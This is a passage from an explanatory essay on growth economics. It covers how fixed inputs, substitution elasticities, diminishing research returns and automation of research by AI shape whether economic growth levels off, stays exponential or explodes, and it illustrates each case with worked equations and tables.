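Investment cannot enlarge the supply of land, minerals or sunlight. In a competitive economy with a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's share of income equals its output elasticity. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income, the accumulable inputs have elasticities that sum to 0.95, and the long-run result changes from endless growth to a plateau. With B = 1:

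0.20 × M^0.95 = 0.05 × M

M^0.05 = 4

M = 4^20 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

The economy levels off, but only after its stock has grown about a trillionfold. Output grows by 14 percent a year at first, 9 percent after 50 years, 7 percent after a century and 4 percent after two centuries. Growth takes about 370 years to fall below 2 percent. After a thousand years the stock is still less than a third of its final level.

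The trillion itself means very little. With a constant B in front of M, the plateau is (4B)^20. A 10 percent higher B multiplies it by almost seven, and halving B divides it by about a million. The next table takes B from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which does not include land, and combines it with a 5 percent share for land:

| Price of an artificial worker | B | Growth of the stock at the start | Final stock, as a multiple of the first |
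|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.51 | 25% | 4 × 10^15 |
| $27,000 | 1.00 | 15% | 10^12 |
| $115,000 | 0.36 | 2.3% | 1,800 |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 1.0% | 44 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | about 0 | none: the stock shrinks slightly |

Whether there is a boom therefore depends on the price of artificial workers. If they are cheap, land with a 5 percent share barely slows growth for generations, but if they are expensive, the economy starts near its plateau.

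The final stock also depends on the share of the fixed input. *GATE* includes an input that nobody can accumulate and lets users set its elasticity from 0 to 0.3. With B = 1, the final stock is about a million at an elasticity of 0.1 and about a hundred at 0.3. The default is 0, so unless the user changes it, growth in *GATE* approaches that of the AK model.

Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier verdict with a fixed input. In an extension of their model, minerals or matter have a 10 percent share and technology stays constant. Capital stops growing at a finite level, output stagnates, and wages end up equal to the return on a machine. The stagnation follows from the elasticities, since 0.9 is below 1. But it may be very far off. With their other parameters and one unit of the fixed input, the stock levels off when

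0.9 × 0.5 × M^(−0.1) = 0.14

which happens at M ≈ 118,000, compared with a starting capital of 4.6.

Trammell and Korinek treat the same land constraint as almost a technicality, largely because they let technology keep improving at a constant rate. Output then grows exponentially in the long run instead of levelling off, but growth doesn't explode. The long-run growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by land's share. With progress of 1 percent a year and a land share of 5 percent, output grows 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when only machines accumulate and their share is a third.

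But the economy can take a very long time to get there. Suppose each unit of the combined stock initially produces a third of a unit of output a year. With technical progress of 1 percent, 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, output grows by 2.6 percent a year at first, 6 percent after 50 years and 9.5 percent after a century. If artificial workers cost $15,000, growth instead starts at about 25 percent and gradually falls toward 20 percent.

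### How easily machines can stand in for land

A 5 percent share of income describes how important land is now. It doesn't determine how important land becomes when everything else is a thousand times more abundant, which depends on the elasticity of substitution σ. The Cobb-Douglas function assumes σ = 1, which keeps the share at 5 percent forever. A function with constant elasticity of substitution allows other values:

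Y = (0.95 × M^ρ + 0.05 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

N is the amount of land, which stays at 1. The next table compares output in three economies that all start with M = 1, an output of 1, a 5 percent share for land and output growth of about 14 percent a year.

| Years | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 13 | 15 |
| 50 | 13.5 | 310 | 800 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 16,000 | 550,000 |
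| In the end | 15.25 | about 3 × 10^11 | no limit |

With σ = 2, machines replace land well enough for growth to settle at 13 percent a year. With σ = 0.5, output could not exceed 20 even with infinitely many machines and workers, and it levels off at 15.25, where wear offsets all new investment. Land's share of income rises from 5 percent to 76 percent, and growth has nearly stopped within fifty years.

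So the choice of σ matters much more than whether land's share is 5 percent or zero. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of σ for energy and other resources are often well below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over longer ones. They suspect that the resource share has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If so, an economy with constant technology would probably look more like the column for σ = 0.5 than the one for σ = 1.

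Yet a good deal of land and energy is still unused, so for now the economy can increase these inputs too. If the amount of land in use grew a hundredfold, the ceiling of 20 would rise to 2,000.

### The knife-edge objection

In a critique of explosive growth for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond objects that the AK model is a knife-edge case because it needs the elasticities to sum to exactly 1. He considers such a model a toy and doubts that anyone can use it to predict the long run.

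He is right about the long run, but in the example with land, where the elasticities of the inputs that can be produced sum to 0.95, output still multiplies about 16,000 times in a century. A small shortfall from 1 is enough to change how growth ends, but it takes a much larger one to prevent a boom. A sum near 1 is also easier to justify here than in older AK models, which assumed constant returns to capital while human labour stayed fixed. If firms can build workers as well, constant returns only require that copying a factory with its whole workforce doubles its output. The sum then falls short of 1 by the elasticity of the inputs that can't be copied.

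Hammond gives several reasons to expect worse returns than that. One is that an unlimited supply of workers makes each worker less valuable, and he cites the low wages and poor conditions of guest workers in Qatar. This would happen if only the number of workers grew, but in the AK model the number of machines grows too, so another worker adds as much as before. Hammond also warns that increasing returns in one firm or city may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. That is a serious problem for models with d above 1, but the boom described in this section doesn't depend on increasing returns.

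He forecasts a temporary, possibly dramatic rise in growth, after which the economy settles at a much higher level. He struggles to imagine growth of 30 percent a year for any sustained period. Qualitatively, this is what happens with d = 0.95, so he and the people he criticises disagree mainly about speed and duration.

Hammond adds that a faster boom must end sooner. This is true if the final level is fixed, for example by the amount of energy that reaches the earth. It is false in the Cobb-Douglas example, because a higher B raises both the growth rate and the final level, and the boom lasts longer.

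### How much room is left

The earth could not hold a trillion times as many machines as we have today, so physical limits would stop growth well before the plateau in the example. Erdil and Besiroglu try to measure how far away those limits are.

Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for them to expand nearly a hundredfold. Energy use could grow even more, judging by how much sunlight reaches the earth. One source puts the possible increase at a thousandfold in one passage and almost ten-thousandfold in another, while Trammell and Korinek put it at more than five-thousandfold. Even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now, output could therefore grow about a hundredfold, which would take seventeen and a half years at 30 percent a year.

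These figures are stronger evidence against an early stop to growth than for a long boom. They measure how much land and sunlight exist, but give little indication of how quickly anyone could build on the land or collect the energy. They do show that a fixed supply of land is compatible with a decade or more of extremely fast growth.

Factories and power plants also take time to build, which could limit growth even if land and energy did not. Erdil and Besiroglu model this delay by having actual investment respond gradually to the money set aside for it, and conclude that it lowers growth only slightly. In their equations, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year grows by 24 percent with an average delay of one year, and by 19 percent with a delay of three years. *GATE* instead makes rapid construction more expensive. By default, expanding the capital stock by 30 percent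 in a year costs 15 percent more than the capital itself, and doubling it costs 50 percent more.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent for fast growth. Its economy grew around 10 percent a year for a long time, and about 15 percent in single years. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base and was catching up with richer countries. His reply has some force, since a country that is catching up can buy machines that already exist elsewhere, while a world economy growing at 30 percent has to make all of them itself.

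Erdil and Besiroglu also try to account for limits that nobody has thought of. By their count, the growth rate of the world economy has risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, human population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. One case is very little evidence for a probability, and they treat the figure as a starting point. Their final estimate is a 10 to 33 percent chance that fixed inputs prevent explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent a year. Considering all objections, including regulation and slow automation, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

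### Looking for signs in the data

If machines had begun to replace labour on this scale, economic statistics should show it. In a 2021 paper on whether an economic singularity is approaching, the economist William Nordhaus listed several signs: machines and labour would become substitutes, growth would speed up, computers and software would make up a rapidly rising share of the capital stock, and capital would take more of national income. Trammell and Korinek report that, of these, he found only a modest rise in capital's share of income, which has other likely explanations. One of the two has updated the tests to 2025 with the same result, and has found little sign of a boom in the supply chains for robots and computers.

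These tests can show that a boom has not started, but they can rule out one in the near future only if it would give some warning. Trammell and Korinek doubt that growth driven by automated research would give much. A boom driven by artificial workers might give more, because firms would buy them at prices up to about $900,000, while the boom could start only if the price were below about $200,000. If the price halved every two and a half years, it would take between five and six years to fall that far, and purchases during that time should show up in Nordhaus's figures. But they would give this warning only if capable artificial workers were expensive when they first appeared. If the software arrives when the computing for one worker already costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, there may be no such warning for jobs that don't need a robot body.

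## What happens when the number of researchers grows

Copying every worker, machine and building in an economy at best doubles its output, so artificial workers alone cannot make growth explode. Growth theorists usually look to ideas for the increasing returns that copying does not provide. A design or a formula is an input to production too, but a firm that opens a second factory doesn't have to invent its product again.

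Economists call such an input nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, the firm makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers makes 100,000 more without further design work. If the firm also doubles the design work to 20,000 hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it has doubled every input and tripled its yearly output of storage.

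The usual argument for constant returns therefore covers only the inputs that need copying. A second Earth would need its own people and machines to match the first, but it could use the first one's designs. Skills, unlike designs, must be copied for each person. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, and a person's skill is lost when they die.

Firms also need a way to pay for nonrival inputs. If the disk maker sold each drive for the cost of making one more, it could pay for its factory and workers but not its engineers. In Romer's model, inventors therefore hold patents, which let them charge more than the cost of production. A patent stops others from making the product but not from studying it, so every invention also helps later researchers.

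### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

Romer writes the growth of technology as

dA/dt = δ × R × A

In Romer's model, the stock of designs, A, grows at the rate δR, where R is research effort and δ is a constant. Doubling research effort therefore permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer measures R by the researchers' education and training, not by their number. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, two million with the same education and training produce 4 percent.

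With a fixed number of researchers, this equation has a feedback exponent of exactly 1. Romer knew how much his result depended on that value, and he called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". He chose the exponent partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

Romer kept the supply of skilled people fixed. If research effort instead grows by 4 percent a year, the growth rate of technology also rises by 4 percent a year, from 2 percent to about 15 percent after 50 years and more than 100 percent after a century. Technology never becomes infinite in finite time, but its growth speeds up enough to make the prediction easy to test.

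Romer's equation makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1995) pointed out that this prediction fails, because the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while growth rates showed no such trend. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers employed in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to a little over 0.75 percent. The workforce grew as well, so growth should have more than tripled under Romer's equation.

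In a second article from the same year, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed Romer's model to fit the record. In the notation now common, his equation is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. Romer's equation is the case λ = 1 and β = 0.

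To find the growth rate g, divide by A:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

For g to stay constant, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at a rate n, then R^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg, so

βg = λn

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.3 percent a year. If it grows faster than that for a while, new ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles at λn/β for any positive β. Jones's model still has a knife-edge condition, though, because research effort must grow exponentially for technology to do so. This fits Growiec's claim that every regular growth pattern needs such a condition.

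The next table shows the level of technology, which starts at 1, for different paths of research effort. The first four rows use Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, and the last uses Romer's. In every row, the research effort before any change produces growth of 1.3 percent a year.

| Research effort | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
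| Grows 4% a year | 1.40 | 1.95 | 3.8 |
| Doubles at once, then grows 4% a year | 1.64 | 2.40 | 4.8 |
| Grows 8% a year | 1.61 | 3.03 | 11.4 |
| Grows 4% a year, Romer's equation | 1.77 | 8.4 | 57 million |

If research effort stays constant, progress never stops, but growth falls to 0.7 percent a year after 25 years and 0.3 percent after a century. If research input grows exponentially, growth is steady in Jones's model, but the growth rate keeps rising without end in Romer's model.

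If the number of researchers doubles overnight, growth doubles to 2.7 percent, then falls to 2 percent after ten years and 1.4 percent after fifty. In the long run, technology is 26 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but it grows no faster. A higher saving rate brings the same kind of gain in Solow's model. Jones concluded that conventional policies such as research subsidies cannot change the long-run growth rate in his model.

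Economists call growth of this kind semi-endogenous. Research inside the economy produces it, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort can grow, which with human researchers ultimately depends on population growth. A country can raise the share of its people who do research, but not above 100 percent. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education improved, the share of people in research rose, and talent was better allocated. He thinks growth could slow markedly once these gains end. Researchers that are themselves products of research would get around the population limit.

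The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r is 1/3, so cumulative research effort must grow eightfold for technology to double.

### Measuring how much harder ideas have become

The best-known attempt to measure the decline is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is spending on research divided by the average income of college-educated men. If laboratories have to hire less talented people as they expand, those people earn less and so add less to the effective number.

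Romer's equation implies that research productivity stays constant. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth in the American economy as a whole with investment in research, software and other intellectual property. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity, the ratio of TFP growth to research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or by half every 13 years.

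For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues measured research by the spending of some forty semiconductor firms and equipment makers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so each researcher's contribution to growth had fallen by a factor of 18. Other ways of counting research across the industry put the fall at a factor of between 8 and 26, while counting only Intel's research puts it at 347. The journal version of the paper keeps the figure of 18.

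| What researchers tried to improve | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | 4.5 |
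| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | |
| Cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 5-fold | |

The last column gives β, the yearly decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology, with λ set to 1. Research productivity fell faster for chips (6.8 percent a year) than for the economy as a whole (5.3 percent), but chips have by far the lowest positive β in the table because they improved so much faster. With a β of 0.2, chips have to become 32 times as good before research productivity halves, while the economy's technology, with a β of 3.4, has to improve by only 23 percent.

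Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The average chip researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. This is compatible with falling research productivity because β lies between 0 and 1. But percentages are the right measure for studying runaway growth, where the question is whether the percentage rate rises.

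The medical evidence is harder to interpret. For new drugs, output is the number approved and input is drug companies' research spending. For cancer and heart disease, output is the years of life saved by lower mortality, and the number of publications stands in for research effort. The gain per published cancer trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. If all cancer publications count as research effort, instead of only trials, the gain per publication fell by a factor of just 1.2 over the whole period.

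Cotton is the exception among the crops, and the economist Matt Clancy notes that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods. Corn and soybeans fit the pattern much better. As in the case studies, research productivity fell at American listed companies, by around 10 percent a year, but the measure of ideas there is growth in sales, employment or market value. A company's sales can slow for many reasons unrelated to research.

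The size of β also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, research productivity in the whole economy would have fallen about 8.5-fold instead of 41-fold, and β would be about 2, still far above zero. A bigger difficulty is that research productivity can fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more research just to defend their market position, and others blame rising red tape. Either would reduce measured productivity even if there were as many easy discoveries left as ever.

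With a fixed number of researchers, however, the estimates are far from runaway growth, which would require a feedback exponent above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the exponent as well below 1 in traditional industries. The exponent, which equals 1 − β, is estimated at −2.4 for the whole economy and at 0.8 for chips, much closer to the threshold.

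### Research spread over more products

Another school of growth theory explains the same history without assuming that ideas get harder to find. In its models, a larger population develops more kinds of products, and research effort per product stays the same. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) gives the example of contraceptives. More types of contraceptive make consumers better off, but improving all of them takes more research.

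Suppose a million researchers work on 100,000 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. If the population, the number of researchers and the range of products all double, each product still has ten researchers and improves by 2 percent a year. The only gain from the extra research is a wider choice of products. Economists call models that work this way second-wave endogenous growth models, because a fixed research effort per product can sustain exponential growth, as it could in Romer's model.

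Bloom and colleagues studied chips and crops partly to test this idea. If it were right, research on corn should not have become less productive just because the economy had more products. They also considered the opposite extreme, in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from new ones. In that case the right test is research productivity across the whole economy, which fell 41-fold.

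A mixture of the two can pass both tests. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell reports an argument by Aghion and colleagues that entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and replace it with one that still has room to improve. Research productivity could then fall for every product that anyone has tracked for decades, while new products keep growth going. Trammell still thinks that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity. He also worries that forecasters of AI's effects, himself included, have relied almost entirely on semi-endogenous models.

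Trammell found that in nearly all the second-wave models, an economy could grow faster by narrowing its range of products. In the example above, halving the range to 50,000 would put twenty researchers on each product and raise growth to 4 percent. Halving it again would raise growth to 8 percent. The models assume that large enough quantities of the remaining products can make up for the lost variety, so an economy that kept narrowing its range would grow faster and faster without adding researchers. If the range can shrink toward zero quickly enough, output becomes infinite in as short a time as one likes. He considers this implausible, not least because any country, or even a firm, could have tried it.

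Young's model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product quickly become almost useless. Trammell finds some version of this assumption reasonable, because perhaps no research team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If there is a limit to how fast any product can improve, fully automating production and research would still speed up growth, though perhaps slowly, because robots would build more robots while their efficiency kept rising. If robots at first multiply by 10 percent a year and efficiency can rise by at most 2 percent a year, growth reaches about 27 percent a year after 50 years and 74 percent after 100. Growth never becomes infinite in finite time, whereas in a standard semi-endogenous model it does if production and research are automated enough, because growth is then hyperbolic.

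One could instead accept the strange implication and conclude that economies have always wasted most of their research. On this view, entrepreneurs keep inventing slightly different products because each entrepreneur needs a patent or trade secret to earn a profit. Automated researchers could then bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not build anything themselves. Trammell thinks this is much less likely than a limit on how fast each product can improve.

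## What happens when research itself is automated

In Jones's model, technology can grow only as fast as the supply of human researchers allows. Artificial researchers could remove that limit, because progress would supply more of them. Better AI software lets the same chips run more researchers, and higher economic output pays for more chips, machines and laboratories. The software feedback loop determines how fast AI systems improve, and the output feedback loop determines how fast the economy grows. The two loops accelerate under different conditions, so one can speed up while the other slows down.

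### Better software runs more researchers

Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips, and its AI systems do all of its research. Let A be the efficiency of its software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers of the same ability, so the number of researchers R is proportional to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β), with R = c × A

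dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β), with k = δ × c^λ

Automation therefore raises the feedback exponent p from 1 − β, its value with a fixed human staff, to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates only if p is above 1, which requires λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1.

A positive feedback loop is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, growth is exponential if software doubles exactly once each time cumulative research effort doubles. For growth to accelerate, software has to double more than once, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

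The percentage growth rate of A is k × A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The next table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | AI researchers, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | AI researchers, β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | Fixed human staff, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 0.87 years | 1.15 years | 1.7 years |
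| 5th | 0.57 years | 1.7 years | 9 years |
| 10th | 0.29 years | 3.5 years | 147 years |
| 20th | 26 days | 14 years | 38,000 years |
| First twenty together | 7.2 years | 101 years | 88,000 years |

With β = 0.4, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and in the model infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. The company has automated all of its research in both cases, but with β = 0.8 its progress keeps slowing down, because each doubling takes about 15 percent more time than the last. Automation still cuts the time needed for a millionfold improvement from 88,000 years to a century.

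The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last. The whole series of doublings therefore takes about 15 years instead of 7.7. For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that r is probably above 1.

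A real company would probably also keep buying chips. If its stock of chips grows at a rate n, the number of artificial researchers grows at g + n, where g is the growth rate of software. For r below 1, growth then settles where

βg = λ(g + n)

g = λn/(β − λ)

Full automation of research can make progress much faster even when the feedback loop is slightly too weak to cause an explosion. Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and the stock of chips grows at rate n. Software efficiency then grows at 3n. If the researchers were people and their number grew at rate n, it would grow at only 0.75n. Full automation thus multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which is four in this example and would be twenty if r were 0.95.

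All of this treats λ as a constant, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible once the number of artificial researchers explodes, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. If λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 as the workforce grows, while β stays at 0.4, then r falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress that was accelerating begins to slow down. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but a value of λ measured on teams of human researchers is weak evidence about its value for teams a million times larger.

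The researchers may also need chips for experiments. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiments is one third, and better software doesn't reduce the chips each experiment needs, the λ in the loop falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With β = 0.4, that is just enough to turn acceleration into steady exponential growth.

### Higher output pays for more research

The software loop can run inside one company, even if the rest of the economy doesn't grow. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, analysed the wider loop for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In that loop, more ideas raise output, more output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. He asked whether this could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100.

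To find out when this loop leads to an explosion, let M be the stock of everything that investment can enlarge, and let γ be the combined elasticity of the inputs that stay fixed:

Y = A × M^(1−γ)

A constant share of output goes into new M, and another constant share, s, pays for research:

dA/dt = δ × (sY)^λ × A^(1−β)

Now suppose that output is, for whatever reason, twice as high as it would otherwise have been. Investment doubles, so M eventually doubles too, which multiplies output by 2^(1−γ). Research effort also doubles, which in the long run leaves technology 2^r times as advanced as it would have been. (In the earlier example, with r = 1/3, this was the 26 percent gain from doubling the number of researchers.) Together they multiply output by

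2^(r + 1 − γ)

If this is more than 2, growth explodes because each round of feedback is stronger than the last. Below 2, the feedback weakens with every round. The condition for an explosion is therefore r > γ.

For the American economy, r is about 1/3. If human labour is fixed, γ is about 0.65 and the exponent is 0.68. Doubling output then leads to a further rise of only 61 percent, which in turn leads to one of 38 percent. If land is the only fixed input, γ is about 0.05 and the exponent is 1.28, so doubling output leads to a further 2.4-fold rise. Both cases have the same r, which is far below the 1 that the software loop needs.

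The economic loop can work with a lower r because it relies on machines and artificial workers as well as ideas. Machines and artificial workers already come close to constant returns, so technology only has to make up for the part of output that depends on fixed inputs. This is also Davidson's answer to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. The models already include that difficulty, but when output can buy researchers, research effort grows fast enough to more than offset it.

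Automating research alone would not be enough here. If research no longer needed people but everything else did, γ would still be about 0.65, well above r. Ignoring land, γ would fall to one third only if machines also took over about half of workers' tasks in production. With human researchers, the feedback is even weaker than 0.68 implies, because a larger research budget would partly go to higher salaries for the same people.

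### Checking the condition

Erdil and Besiroglu prove the same condition in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They write it as r + d > 1, where d is the returns to scale of the accumulable inputs, or 1 − γ. With r at about 0.32, d must exceed about 0.68. They think the returns to labour and capital together are well above that, and judge it very unlikely (a chance of 1 to 10 percent) that unexpectedly hard research would prevent explosive growth. They are less sure about inputs other than labour and capital, because no general argument can settle how heavily a much larger economy would depend on inputs it cannot accumulate.

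Proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) reports an error in the proof of a related example that Jones had published with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025, the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced another correct proof, which Jones (2026) considers more elegant.

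The proof by Erdil and Besiroglu also shows how strong the feedback is. For the economy as a whole, the feedback exponent is

p = 1 + (r − γ) / (1/β + 1 − γ)

With λ = 1, β = 3 and γ = 0.05, p is about 1.22, so output has to grow about 23-fold for the growth rate to double. On this path, output reaches infinity about 150 years after the economy is growing by 3 percent a year, and about 15 years after it is growing by 30 percent. An economy that meets the condition for an explosion can therefore have a century of growth that looks fairly ordinary, unless cheap artificial workers have already raised the growth rate by other means.

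The condition also assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 1, which keeps γ constant. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, land's share passes one third once machines and artificial workers have grown about 9.5-fold. From then on γ exceeds r, and growth, which had been accelerating, begins to slow.

Growth might also stay exponential because of market forces rather than scarce inputs. Davidson discusses a model by Pietro Peretto in which new firms spread research more thinly, much as in the second-wave models. Davidson doubts the model's implication that the number of firms grows faster than the population, but it made him somewhat more willing to believe that market forces could hold growth steady.

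Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent probability that semi-endogenous models explain recent growth. Even if AI robots could do everything a human worker can at a lower cost, he says only that the probability of explosive growth would be more than one third. Much of his remaining doubt is about bottlenecks the models leave out, such as regulation, physical experiments and transporting materials.

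### Combining the loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts both loops into one semi-endogenous model. The model has a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who can then improve software, medicine or the next generation of chips. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

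In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the condition in terms of money: growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar in output. To apply the condition, they need today's labour share, the strength of diminishing returns in each area of technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

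They find that 13 percent is enough if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. The figure covers tasks that workers used to perform in producing goods and services and in research on chips, software and other technology, so automating 13 percent of AI research alone would not meet the condition. AI could reach that share by taking over a small part of everyone's job rather than replacing 13 percent of workers completely.

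A rough version of the model shows how the number can be so low. Let f be the share of tasks that AI performs in every sector, and suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Every sector then gains the equivalent of f percent more labour. Three things follow:

- Chips improve by 5f percent. The r of 5 comes from the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips.
- Software improves by f percent, if r for software is 1, a round number chosen for the example.
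- Output rises by about 1.5f percent. Technology adds f/3 and artificial workers add 0.65f, and dividing the sum by 0.65 accounts for the extra machines that higher output pays for.

Better chips, better software and higher spending on chips all increase the supply of AI labour. The initial 1 percent therefore leads to a further 7.5f percent, and growth explodes if 7.5f is above 1. The table shows the threshold with and without the two AI technologies:

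| What increases the supply of AI labour | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Higher output only | 66% |
| Higher output and better software | 40% |
| Higher output, better software and better chips | 13% |

The exact match with the published figure is partly luck, since the full model differs in its details. But the threshold hardly depends on r for software, falling only from 14 to 12 percent as that r rises from 0.5 to 2. It depends more on r for chips, and would be 29 percent if that were 1 instead of 5.

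In the published calibration, Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, compared with five times as much in the rough version. The low threshold thus depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as they did between 1971 and 2014. If chip design is approaching a physical limit, past diminishing returns are a poor guide to future ones.

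Growth can rise a great deal before automation reaches the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. In the rough version, with a steadily growing human workforce, automating 4 percent raises the rate by a little over a third, 7 percent doubles it, and 12 percent multiplies it by about nine. Growth climbs this way for the same reason as in the example of the company that keeps buying chips, where the multiplier grew without limit as r approached 1.

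The loops can also explode together when neither would alone. Suppose AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and r for software is 0.75, as in the slowing example. With a fixed supply of chips, software progress slows. But the other sectors add 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, which brings the total to 1.08, just above the threshold. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues combine full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere and get a singularity within six years.

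Fully automating research is therefore not enough to guarantee an explosion, because r can be below 1 and the rest of the economy may provide too little feedback. In these models it isn't always necessary either, since people still do 87 percent of research tasks at the 13 percent threshold. That threshold is a much weaker requirement than Davidson's in 2021, when he thought explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks.

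Davidson and colleagues warn that the 13 percent threshold depends on Cobb-Douglas production, which rules out the possibility that tasks only people can do will hold back output. If AI labour on 13 percent of research tasks grows a millionfold, while people do as much of the remaining work as before, the amount of research rises sixfold under Cobb-Douglas. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, it would rise by at most 15 percent.

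They also warn that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinity, and that their six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks too. The column presents the result as a statement about what is possible. (One of its authors, Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, but he did the research at the University of Virginia.)

If human tasks do hold back output, each addition to the AI workforce adds less than the one before, and the feedback fades. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for this. Reaching 13 percent would then not be enough by itself, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the remaining 87 percent shrinks.

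## Why an unlimited supply of one input gives a finite gain
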